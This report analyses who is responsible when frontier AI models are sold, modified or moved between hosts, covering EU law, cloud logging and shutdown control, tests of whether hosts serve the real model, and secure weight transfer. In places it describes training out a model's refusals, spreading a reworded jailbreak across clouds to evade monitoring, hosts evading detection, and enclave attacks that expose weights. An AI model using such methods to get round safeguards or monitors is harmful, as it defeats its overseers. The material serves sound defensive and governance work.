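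Training A's model took 3×10^26 operations, so the one-third threshold is 10^26. If C fine-tunes the model with 2×10^24 operations, it uses one fiftieth of the threshold, so it does not become the provider on this measure. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word). If all of A's trillion weights are in use, C would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than companies normally use to adapt a model.

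If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at one third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. C's run would still be below this, but a run of 4×10^24 would not. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make customers who modify its model providers at a much lower level of computing, in A's case one thirtieth.

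The one-third test applies only when someone other than the provider makes the change. If A changes the model, or another company changes it on A's behalf, the result is another version of the same model, however much computing the change takes. So after a share purchase, C could leave all further training to A's staff, and A would remain the provider. When a customer fine-tunes the model through A's API, the Commission may regard A as the modifier, because A controls the weights.

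### Whether computing power is a good measure

The threshold has some advantages. Developers can usually estimate how much computing they use. Because the same adaptation takes more computing on a larger model, a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. Heavy modification also tends to involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to the provider's duties on copyright and training data. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

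Measuring a modification by the computing it uses works badly for the change that matters most here, the removal of a model's refusals. Suppose D's engineer removes them by training the model on 10 million tokens. That takes about 6×10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold, yet the altered model may help anyone with access to it break into a network. Endal and colleagues object that modifications using little computing can greatly change a model's risks, and that firms further down the chain may find the computing hard to measure.

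In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a search for risks that a modification creates or increases. According to Endal and colleagues' summary, jailbreaking a model by manipulating its parameters would count as a substantial modification under this proposal. The combined test would take more judgement than a computing threshold alone and give companies less certainty, but it would cover D's engineer.

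The present guidelines might also cover the engineer, since the main test is whether the change is significant and the computing threshold is only indicative. Removing refusals makes the model more dangerous in use. D could reply that the Commission does not let developers avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to their safeguards, because the model poses the risk anyway. D could argue that if safeguards don't reduce a model's systemic risk for that purpose, removing them doesn't increase it.

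D's argument is clever but weak, because the guidelines also treat safeguards as a way to reduce the risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports D better, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. To become a provider, D would also have to place the altered model on the market. Internal use counts at least when it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. One engineer's secret copy may not meet either condition, even if the attack itself affects patients in an EU hospital.

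If D is not a provider, A's duties matter more. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that A should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so A's risk assessment should cover what happens if a licensee trains out the refusals.

Another weakness of the guidelines is that they do not count the computing that went into A's model when another company distils it by training a new model on its outputs. If C used 5×10^24 operations for the new model, including those needed to generate private training text, C would be its provider. But the model would fall below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, even if it had acquired much of the original's ability to exploit software. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model if it knew enough about the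 model's abilities.

### What a new provider takes on

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own change. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used for the modification.

The guidelines do not apply this limit to the duties for systemic risk. If the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the guidelines presume that the modified one is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If C modified A's model with 1.5×10^26 operations, it could confine its paperwork to its own training but would have to evaluate the complete model, because it could not test the change separately.

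A must keep three sets of documents on its model:

- **For the AI Office, on request:** the architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use.
- **For firms building the model into AI systems:** its intended tasks, acceptable uses, capabilities, limits and technical requirements, with information about the training data. A must supply this without waiting to be asked.
- **For the public:** a summary of the content used in training.

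None of these sets contains everything a new provider needs to take over the model. A firm that modifies the model without building it into a system is not clearly entitled even to the second set. C should therefore use its contract to obtain the training-compute figure, full evaluation results, known weaknesses and past incident reports.

#### The authorised representative

Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office. A needs a representative, and B does not become one merely by hosting the model in Ireland. If C becomes a provider and is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative under a separate mandate, because A's representative acts only for A. A's representative may still have the documents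 years after the sale, which is useful if A has closed.

#### The open-source exemptions

Developers of open-source models do not need a representative or the first two sets of documents, though they do need a copyright policy and a public training summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and let everyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, but one with proportionate safety restrictions can.

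The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so A would still have all the provider's duties if it published its weights, even though it could no longer control the copies.

### High-risk systems under Article 25

For systems in areas such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the Act has a clearer rule on changing providers. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current text, as amended in July 2026. Another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

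- puts its name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Putting a new brand on a high-risk system is enough to change its provider, though the parties can allocate the duties differently by contract. Rebranding a general-purpose model does not change its provider.

The earlier provider then loses that role for the system, but it must help its successor. The July amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about the system's known limitations and how it fails, and targeted access for testing. This would be a good model for handing over controlled capabilities, because a buyer needs information about failures at least as much as the product manual.

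The earlier provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Developers have a second reason to include such a statement, because draft Commission guidance would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its documents did not exclude high-risk uses, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Such a statement in A's terms could therefore reduce A's duties and leave a company that ignored it without the information it needed to make the system safe.

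Article 25 partly compensates for this. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If A knowingly licensed its model for a recruitment tool, it would have to make such an agreement.

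The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products, so Article 25 has little practical effect before then. Mayer Brown adds that systems already in service by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A's restricted version may never be covered, because a recital to the Act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

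### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

Whereas the AI Act determines who must manage a model's risks, the revised Product Liability Directive covers who must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was negligent. The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive still governs A's existing model. That could change if A updates the model, because according to DataGuidance, a substantial modification made through a software update counts as making the product available again.

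Software is a product under the European Union's new directive. A recital includes software that runs in the cloud or that customers use as an online service, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not mention models on their own, but a model built into a system would probably count at least as a component, whose maker can also be liable.

#### When the maker keeps control

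A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, this defence fails if the cause was software, an update, a missing update or a substantial modification, and was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates and covers changes by others that the manufacturer authorises.

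The defence is therefore of little use to A for the version it runs through B, because A can change that version at any time. For D's copy, much depends on the licence. If A permits D to retrain the model, the resulting change may still be within A's control. If the licence forbids D to remove the model's refusals and D does so anyway, A has a much better argument that the change was outside its control, so the ban may determine who pays compensation even though it cannot physically stop D.

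#### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a firm takes on the maker's liability for a substantial modification only if it made the change outside the maker's control and then supplied the product or put it into service. The directive has no computing threshold. Under its default definition, a modification is substantial if it changed the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee, and also created a hazard or increased the risk.

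Removing refusals fits the part about risk very well. But the AI Act gives A a reason to predict this change, and a more thorough risk assessment by A strengthens D's argument that A remains the only manufacturer.

Hacker and Holweg want every new provider under the AI Act to also be a new manufacturer under the directive, which would give companies one answer instead of two. This would work tolerably with their own test, which considers risk, but importing the one-third threshold into liability law would protect people who use little compute to strip out safeguards. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability, so a court is free to reach a different result.

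#### Importers and representatives

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer that places its product on the EU market and the manufacturer's authorised representative can also be liable, so an injured person does not have to pursue A in California. If C's Irish subsidiary brought A's next model into the EU, it would be the importer. If A sold access directly from California, there might be no importer, and the injured person could claim against A's representative. The directive defines a representative as someone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the manufacturer. A representative under the AI Act may well meet that definition. Anyone taking on that role for A should ask for insurance or a promise of reimbursement.

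### The same facts under both laws

The table assumes that A's model, or a product containing it, is new enough for the directive to apply. The first column of answers concerns the provider of the general-purpose model, not the provider of any system built on it.

| Facts | Provider under the AI Act | Liable as manufacturer if the product is defective |
|---|---|---|
| A sells through B in Ireland | A | A |
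| C sells A's unchanged model under C's name | A | A and C |
| C builds A's model into its own product | A | C for the product; A if its model was the defective component |
| A excludes the EU, but C brings the model in as part of a system | C | C; A can argue that it never placed the model on the EU market |
| C fine-tunes with 2×10^24 operations and sells the result under A's name | Probably A | A if it authorised the change; C if the change was substantial and outside A's control |
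| D removes the refusals and puts the altered model into service | Probably A, unless the change in risk is enough | D, unless A foresaw or authorised the change |

The largest difference is in branding. C can sell A's model under its own name without becoming the model's provider, but the directive makes C liable as a manufacturer because it presents itself as one. This is sensible for the injured person, who may never have heard of A. It also means C could owe compensation for a defect that only A had a duty to look for under the AI Act.

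In the attack on the hospital, the directive would help patients more than the hospital. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A patient hurt because the attack delayed an operation could claim, but the hospital would have to use contract or negligence law to recover the cost of rebuilding its network. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The restricted version is meant to find software flaws, so that ability alone would hardly be a defect. A claim against A would have to rest on something more specific, such as refusals that were far too easy to remove.

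Neither A nor C could use the sale agreement as a defence against the patient, because a contract cannot limit or exclude a company's liability under the directive (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

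## Moving a model to another host

Company A remains the provider under EU law when another company hosts its model, but the host may then hold the logs and control whether the model is shut down. How much control A gives up depends on the hosting arrangement.

| Arrangement | Holds the weights | Holds the keys | Sees the logs | Screens users | Can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
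| Managed cloud service | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, sometimes also the developer | Cloud company; the developer too, for restricted models | Cloud company; the developer mostly through its contract |
| Rented computers | Developer, on another firm's machines | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the machines' owner can also cut it off |
| Customer's isolated network | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
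| Third-party hosting of open weights | Each host, and anyone else who downloads them | Each host; the weights need no decryption key | Each host | Each host, if it chooses to | Each host, for its own copy |

### Managed clouds

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models through two services that divide custody differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the service of that name, while AWS handles login, access permissions and billing. On the other service, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model. When a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, AWS copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the developer cannot enter. AWS also sets the usage limits on Bedrock, whereas Anthropic sets them on the service it runs. AWS's security certifications, including those for US government work, cover Bedrock but not Anthropic's service. Customers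 with the strictest security rules may therefore end up on Bedrock, where the developer has less control.

Anthropic tries to keep some control through rules that "follow the model" to every cloud. Its *Covered Models* applies them to all versions of Fable and Mythos. Prompts and outputs stay on file for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them. Anthropic is temporarily letting some customers use Fable without retention, but its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover their traffic.

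Anthropic wants 30 days of logs because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version gets through.

Who reads those logs on Bedrock has changed since June. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported objections from a customer with health data, whose privacy agreement was with AWS, and criticism that the setting went live without notice to security teams. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days, carries out any human review itself and sends none of it to Anthropic. AWS reviews data only for models whose developers require it, which may be why Anthropic's cyber programme still treats Bedrock as lacking human review.

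Google Cloud tells customers they must share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there, though neither company explains this. Google's staff can question customers about flagged prompts and suspend their access. Google is more lenient with the Cyber Permissive version of its own Gemini 4 Argon, exempting customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review by default.

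A host can also add safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues controls on running models, lists a Google filter for suspected child sexual abuse images that applies to Claude in addition to Anthropic's own controls.

Dividing the logs among hosts makes patterns harder to find. An attacker could split the reworded prompts evenly across three clouds, and a reviewer at each would see only a third of the campaign. AWS may share anonymised classifier statistics with developers, which could show that a type of attack is increasing but not who is behind it. Evidence can also be split within a single cloud, because Bedrock stores retained data in the region that processed the request. If A used Bedrock in Virginia and Ireland, an investigator would have to search both regions.

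### Rented computers, isolated networks and open weights

B's service is closer to renting computers to A, because A runs the software, holds the keys and reads the logs. B can still cut A off, and A depends on hardware protections and on B's honesty to keep the weights secret while the model runs.

A model's host may also compete with its developer. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, although Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. Such a host can see how much computing its customer uses, and has a reason to give scarce machines to its own models when the contract ends. The customer therefore needs a long notice period, a ban on the host using what it learns, and a second host that could take over.

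On an isolated network, the customer controls everything in the table. If D's network has no internet connection, A receives no logs, and D's staff have to carry each update in by hand.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it does not even have a contract with a known customer, and any company can host the model with or without safeguards. Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, concluded in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that quality becomes harder to control as weights become more open and hosts more varied.

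### What moves with the weights

The trained refusals are A's only safeguards that move with the weights. The new host has to rebuild the classifiers, monitoring, user checks, rate limits and incident contacts, or the developer has to supply them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's caution comes from its weights. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested biology prompts and found that nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried a single safety-policy code. It therefore attributes them to the route by which users reach the model, including any filters, rather than to the weights alone. Filters can have a large effect, even on harmless questions. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), the classifier around Claude Opus 5 refused all 27 pilot questions on a reasoning benchmark, while the safety layer had no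 effect on Opus 4.8's score.

A model that looks very cautious on its developer's service may therefore be much less cautious on another host. Before sending the weights, A should switch off its classifiers in a secure test environment and measure how often the model still refuses.

The next table shows what happens to each safeguard when D moves from the restricted version on A's service to a copy on its own premises.

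| Safeguard | On A's service | On D's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | In the weights, until someone trains them out |
| Classifiers for biology and chemistry | A runs and updates them | None, unless A supplies them and D runs them |
| Monitoring across requests | A can compare D's traffic with other customers' | D sees only its own traffic, if it keeps logs |
| User checks | A approves D and limits the number of users | D decides which staff have access |
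| Rate limits | A sets them | D's hardware is the only limit |
| Suspension | A can close an account | Only D can stop the copy |
| Incident response | A's staff see the alert | D has to notice the problem and call A |

The move changes little for cyber classifiers, because the restricted version already runs without them. D mainly loses A's outside monitoring, which might detect one of D's engineers attacking other companies' networks through the hosted service. On D's premises, only the engineer's colleagues could detect this.

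D also benefits, because its lists of unrepaired flaws never leave the building and it would probably keep working through a shutdown like that of June 2026. These are serious advantages for a defender of critical systems, and they are the best argument for allowing such copies.

### Whether hosts serve the same model

A model can behave differently on a new host even when the right file is delivered. Hosts choose their own settings and serving software, and many save memory by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation). A dishonest host can also answer some requests with a cheaper model.

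*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a host is serving the original model, using only the text it returns. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from the original weights, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match each other more than answers from different sources do, the host is serving something different. In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had published. Some of these outputs differed more than those of an entirely different model would have. The test does not reveal the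 cause of a difference, which may be carelessness or dishonesty.

A host that tries to avoid detection is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text classifiers distinguished quantised models from the originals about half the time, no better than guessing. When a host used a quantised model for one answer in five, model equality testing flagged it hardly more often than it would flag an honest host. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the original model. Token probabilities are stronger evidence, but some hosts do not provide them. An auditor cannot simply compare answers word for word, because on 100 prompts with random sampling turned off, commercial hosts' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy.

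*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, handles legitimate differences between hosts better. It uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is, subtracts the surprise expected from that model, and divides by the standard deviation. It then finds the temperature (a setting for randomness) at which these scores average closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of a host's settings. It flags answers that still score above three as suspicious.

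*API-TAIL* (2026) collected 143,955 responses and wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of catching a host that replaced one answer in ten, using 200 requests. In another setting, it never caught the host when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform. This gap matters for safety because a host that failed to install A's latest version would be serving the previous release. The method also needs the weights, so A could use it but most outside auditors could not.

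The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow" services used in 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed a test of the model's identity. The test was 96 per cent accurate on known models, so test errors probably explain few of the failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

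The resellers' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than the official services' scores. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini service scored 0.90 and the resellers about 0.67. Under another, a resold GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 and the official version 0.02, a gap small enough to be noise. The resellers hide their sources and bypass developers' regional limits, so their results are a poor guide to how a contracted host like B would perform.

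The same model can still behave differently across contracted and open-weight hosts because of ordinary engineering mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests to check when the model calls a tool (another piece of software) and whether the call is correctly formatted. In November 2025 Moonshot tested Kimi K2 Thinking at 11 outside companies and on two open-source serving packages. The share of correctly formatted calls ranged from 100 per cent at Fireworks to 83 per cent at Chutes, with Google at 86 per cent. For an earlier model, K2 0905, the lowest share was 72 per cent. Groq's calls on that model were all correctly formatted, but too many came at the wrong moments, and it scored 69.5 per cent for similarity to Moonshot's service. The pass mark was 80 per cent, which Moonshot set after its own service averaged 84 per cent in repeated runs.

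vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt to run K2 on vLLM, a common serving package, as "broken", although Moonshot's own service had produced no format errors in the same test. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find such faults before customers do. Its full set of six checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. The checks include long answers, which can expose damage from quantisation that does not show in short ones.

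Differences in error handling can also disable a safeguard. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) analysed data from late 2025 and found that hosts of the same open model charged similar list prices but differed in speed, maximum input length and error messages. The researchers work for a company that compares hosts, so they have an interest in finding differences, though Moonshot's results point the same way. Anthropic's service reports a refusal as a structured code that a customer's software can read. If a new host garbled that code, the software might not recognise the refusal and so might fail to switch to a weaker model.

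Only the study of resellers measured safety, by examining answers to harmful requests. None of the studies tested whether a host's monitoring, user checks or off switch worked.

### Claude on classified networks

According to Anthropic, the US military was using Claude in early 2026 for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use Claude. In March it formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

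One issue in the case was what a developer can do once its model is on someone else's classified network. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) summarises a March declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who stated that the company could not remotely disable Claude, change its behaviour or enter military systems once the model was operating there. Newsday reported that Anthropic repeated in a 96-page appeal filing in April that it could not manipulate the deployed model. According to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026), Anthropic also denied in the filing that it had any visibility into the model, and pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

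The government complained that Anthropic was interfering in how the military used the technology in sensitive operations and might manipulate the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes the Pentagon as demanding unfettered control.

Anthropic's statements helped its case, but they fit how an isolated network works, and the Pentagon could check them more easily than anyone else. They address the fear of remote sabotage well, but don't fully address the broader worry that the developer decides what the model will refuse each time it trains a new version. Testing before deployment reduces that risk, but testers cannot try every situation that might arise in a war.

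The same facts make it harder for Anthropic to enforce its own limits. A company that cannot see how a customer uses a model cannot tell whether the customer is breaking the contract. Its main remaining power is to withhold the next version. A would be in the same position with D, except that D is much easier to sue than a defence ministry.

The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. Scientific American reports that swapping models takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, estimated that removal would take at least three months, partly because operators would have to check that the replacements worked as the military expected. A plan to return to an old host is therefore of little use unless someone keeps that host ready.

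### An acceptance test for a new host

Suppose A wants to move its model from B to another cloud provider. A should run the test below on the new provider's live systems while B continues to serve customers. The test is a proposal, and most of its numbers are judgements.

1. A sends at least 200 new prompts to both hosts and compares the answers with a method like *API-TAIL*. It also repeats Moonshot's tool-calling checks, setting the pass mark by testing B against itself.
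2. A sends 300 varied requests of each kind that the safeguards should stop. If none gets through, A can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for similar requests is below 1 per cent. A also sends harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass otherwise.
3. A's testers spread one simulated attack across several accounts and both regions. The people who review the logs have a day to find it, without a warning.
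4. Testers try to open the restricted version from an unapproved account and from the account of someone who has left an approved organisation. They also try to exceed the rate limits.
5. A orders the host to stop one account, then the whole restricted version, at night. Each must stop within 15 minutes.
6. Each side calls the other's incident contact at an unannounced hour and reaches a person who has authority to act.

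A's head of safeguards signs for the first three items, and the host's head of security signs for the other three. Neither should report to the manager responsible for the date of the move. If either refuses to sign, no traffic moves. After both have signed, A sends 1 per cent of the general version's traffic to the new host, then 10 per cent, then all of it, with several days at each stage. The restricted version moves last.

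Any of these events should send the traffic back to B:

- An unapproved user gets an answer from the restricted version.
- Classifiers or logging fail for more than 15 minutes.
- The host misses the deadline for a shutdown order.
- The host changes the model's precision or the serving software without telling A.
- The model falls below a pass mark in two weekly tests in a row.

Someone on duty at A must be able to order the return without a meeting. B has to keep its copy and enough spare computers for about a month, which costs money and leaves an extra copy of the weights. The risk from that copy is modest as long as it stays encrypted and A holds the keys.

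D should pass a similar test before it first starts its own copy. A cannot send test requests into an isolated network, so one of A's engineers must be present while D's staff run them. To return to the old host, D would stop its copy and use the restricted version through B again. A cannot force D to do this from outside, so the licence should list the events that oblige D to stop and name the person at D who must stop the copy.

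## Checking the handover and securing the copies

An acceptance test shows how a model behaves on its new host, but not whether the file is the one the parties agreed on or whether anyone else could read it on the way. Suppose C buys A's assets, and the weights have to move from A to a data centre run by C's US subsidiary. A and C can check most of that delivery in an afternoon with free software, but stopping others from copying the weights before or after delivery is much harder.

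### The transfer in eight steps

The most detailed plan for protecting weights comes from the US research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy individually. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies at all. Once A has that approval, the transfer could go as follows:

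1. A lists every file in the package and computes a hash of each one, a short code that acts as the file's fingerprint.
2. A signs the list, so that C can check who made it.
3. A encrypts the files with a new key that it uses for nothing else, then hashes the encrypted files and signs that second list too.
4. A sends the encrypted files and both lists, over a network or on disks, and holds back the key.
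5. C hashes what has arrived and compares the results with the second list.
6. A and C release the key to a machine that both have approved.
7. The machine decrypts the files and compares them with the first list. C then runs a short test of the model's behaviour.
8. Both sides sign the handover record, and responsibility passes to C.

The second list is necessary because encryption changes every file. Without it, C would need the key before it could check anything, and A would have to release the key without knowing whether the package had arrived intact.

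### Hashes, signatures and the keys behind them

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. C can therefore check a terabyte by comparing short codes. Computing them takes just over eight minutes at 2 gigabytes a second.

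A list of hashes on its own protects C only against accidental changes, because someone who altered the weights could alter the list to match. To guard against this, A signs the list digitally with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with a mathematically linked public key, and the check fails if the list has changed since A signed it.

C must not take A's public key from the package itself, because an impostor could have supplied matching files, list and key. C should get the key by a separate route, for instance in person when the two companies sign the contract. A has to guard its private key just as carefully, since whoever holds it can sign as A. The safest place for it is a hardware device that signs without revealing the key and needs two people to operate. After the sale, C should sign the files again with its own key, because former staff of A may still control the old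 one.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A single signature covers a list of the weights, the settings and any other files that belong with the model. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Organisations can sign with their own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login identity.

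In an episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group behind the format, recommends Sigstore because it leaves signers with no long-lived key to lose. For a confidential sale, A should use a private installation, because the public one keeps an open log of signatures that could reveal the transfer.

### What the documents prove

A valid signature shows that somebody with A's private key signed these exact files. The model may still be dangerous, and A may have had no right to send it. Maruseac points out that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. He also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If A had unknowingly built its model on a checkpoint like that, its signature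 would still be valid.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends signing every checkpoint, verifying it before the next stage of training uses it, and keeping logs that reveal tampering. These measures would catch a change made between training stages, but not poisoned data that A itself added during a stage.

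An AI bill of materials fills part of that gap. It lists what went into a model, such as training datasets, earlier models and software. For each source of training data, the Coalition for Secure AI wants a record of the exact version, the origin, a checksum (a code similar to a hash) and any processing. If A discovers a year after the sale that one dataset was poisoned, C can use the list to find which of its models are affected. Maruseac hopes that software will eventually compile these lists from signed records, which would be more reliable than relying on staff's memory.

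A bill of materials is a statement by its author, and a signature on it proves only who made the statement. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean's proposal on the signing project's GitHub page, distinguishes a bill of materials from two other documents that should accompany a model. The table adds the hash list and the hardware attestation, which the next part of this section explains.

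| Document | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash list | The files match the list | Who made the list |
| Signature | The list is unchanged since someone with A's key signed it | Whether the model is safe, whether A could lawfully send it, who else has a copy |
| Provenance statement | How A claims to have built the model | Whether the claim is true |
| Bill of materials | What A claims went into the model | Whether A left anything out |
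| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine was running when it reported | Whether that software has flaws, and what happens later |

These documents can easily get separated from the model. In the current OMS format, each statement is its own file, so a model with a long history could arrive with dozens of files. OpenSSF's working group wants to combine them, but in its first proposal each statement is one line of a text file, and somebody could delete a line. Until the group solves this, the handover record should state how many documents belong to the model.

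The documents also no longer match the model once it changes. In ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, every statement refers to a single hash of the whole model. If C stores the weights at lower precision, that hash changes, and C has to sign the new version itself. Recognising an altered model whose documents are missing requires other methods.

### Releasing the key to an approved machine

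Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a machine decrypts them to run the model, and an administrator could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the chip set aside a protected area, often called an enclave, that the rest of the machine cannot read. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia extended this protection from ordinary processors to AI chips, separating the privileges of the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that supplies the computers.

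Before A releases the key, it needs evidence that C's machine has such an enclave and is running the agreed software. This evidence is called an attestation, and the hardware signs it with a key built into the chip. NVIDIA describes a service that compares reports from the AI chip and the main processor with a list of known good values. If they match, the owner's system can send the decryption key into the enclave. This normally happens once, when the machine starts, so it does not slow individual requests. In a related NVIDIA design, a program called a key broker holds the key and releases it only after a successful check.

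RAND sets stricter conditions. The enclave should resist physical attack, run only audited and signed code, and output only the model's responses. The key that encrypts the weights should never exist outside the enclave, whereas Nvidia's broker holds it before the enclave does. A and C could come close to RAND's condition by having the enclave generate its own key pair. A would then encrypt the transfer key so that only that enclave could decrypt it.

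A still has to trust several parties:

- **The chipmakers.** Their built-in keys sign the reports, and with Nvidia's service the company that made the AI chip also checks it.
- **Whoever wrote and reviewed the approved software.** An attestation shows that the agreed program is running, even if the agreed program leaks.
- **Whoever runs the key broker.** If C ran it, C could change the rules and release the key to any machine it liked, so A should run it until the sale closes.
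- **The people in the building.** Commercial designs for AI chips generally do not promise to withstand someone who can tamper with the hardware.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have found several kinds of weakness in these enclaves. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports on work by its researcher Daniel Genkin and names products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes a software attack that let a host interfere with data inside an enclave, and a 2024 technique for recovering model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. It also records that in 2022 some machines kept passing attestation for months after their flaws became public. A should therefore check the date of the list of approved values as well as the attestation result.

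Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its reported location. That person could probably also use the key to fake a report about the chip's software. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, add that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

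These weaknesses matter less for the sale than for D's licence. C needs to be kept from the weights only between delivery and closing, perhaps a few days, after which C owns them. D would have the hardware on its own premises for years. An enclave there would stop a curious administrator and make copying harder for a criminal who had broken into D's network, but A should not count on it to stop a determined D.

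An enclave also protects only what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers only the time when the model is running, and gives insecure backups as an example of what it leaves out. Even if A encrypted the delivery perfectly, a thief could steal a readable backup that A kept on an ordinary server.

### Splitting the key

Neither company should be able to open the package alone before closing. A can arrange this by splitting the key into two shares. Suppose the key is four bits long, 1011. A keeps a random share, say 0110, and gives C the other share, 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and A's share differ. Anyone with both shares can recover the key by comparing them in the same way. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. A real key would have 256 bits, but the method is the same.

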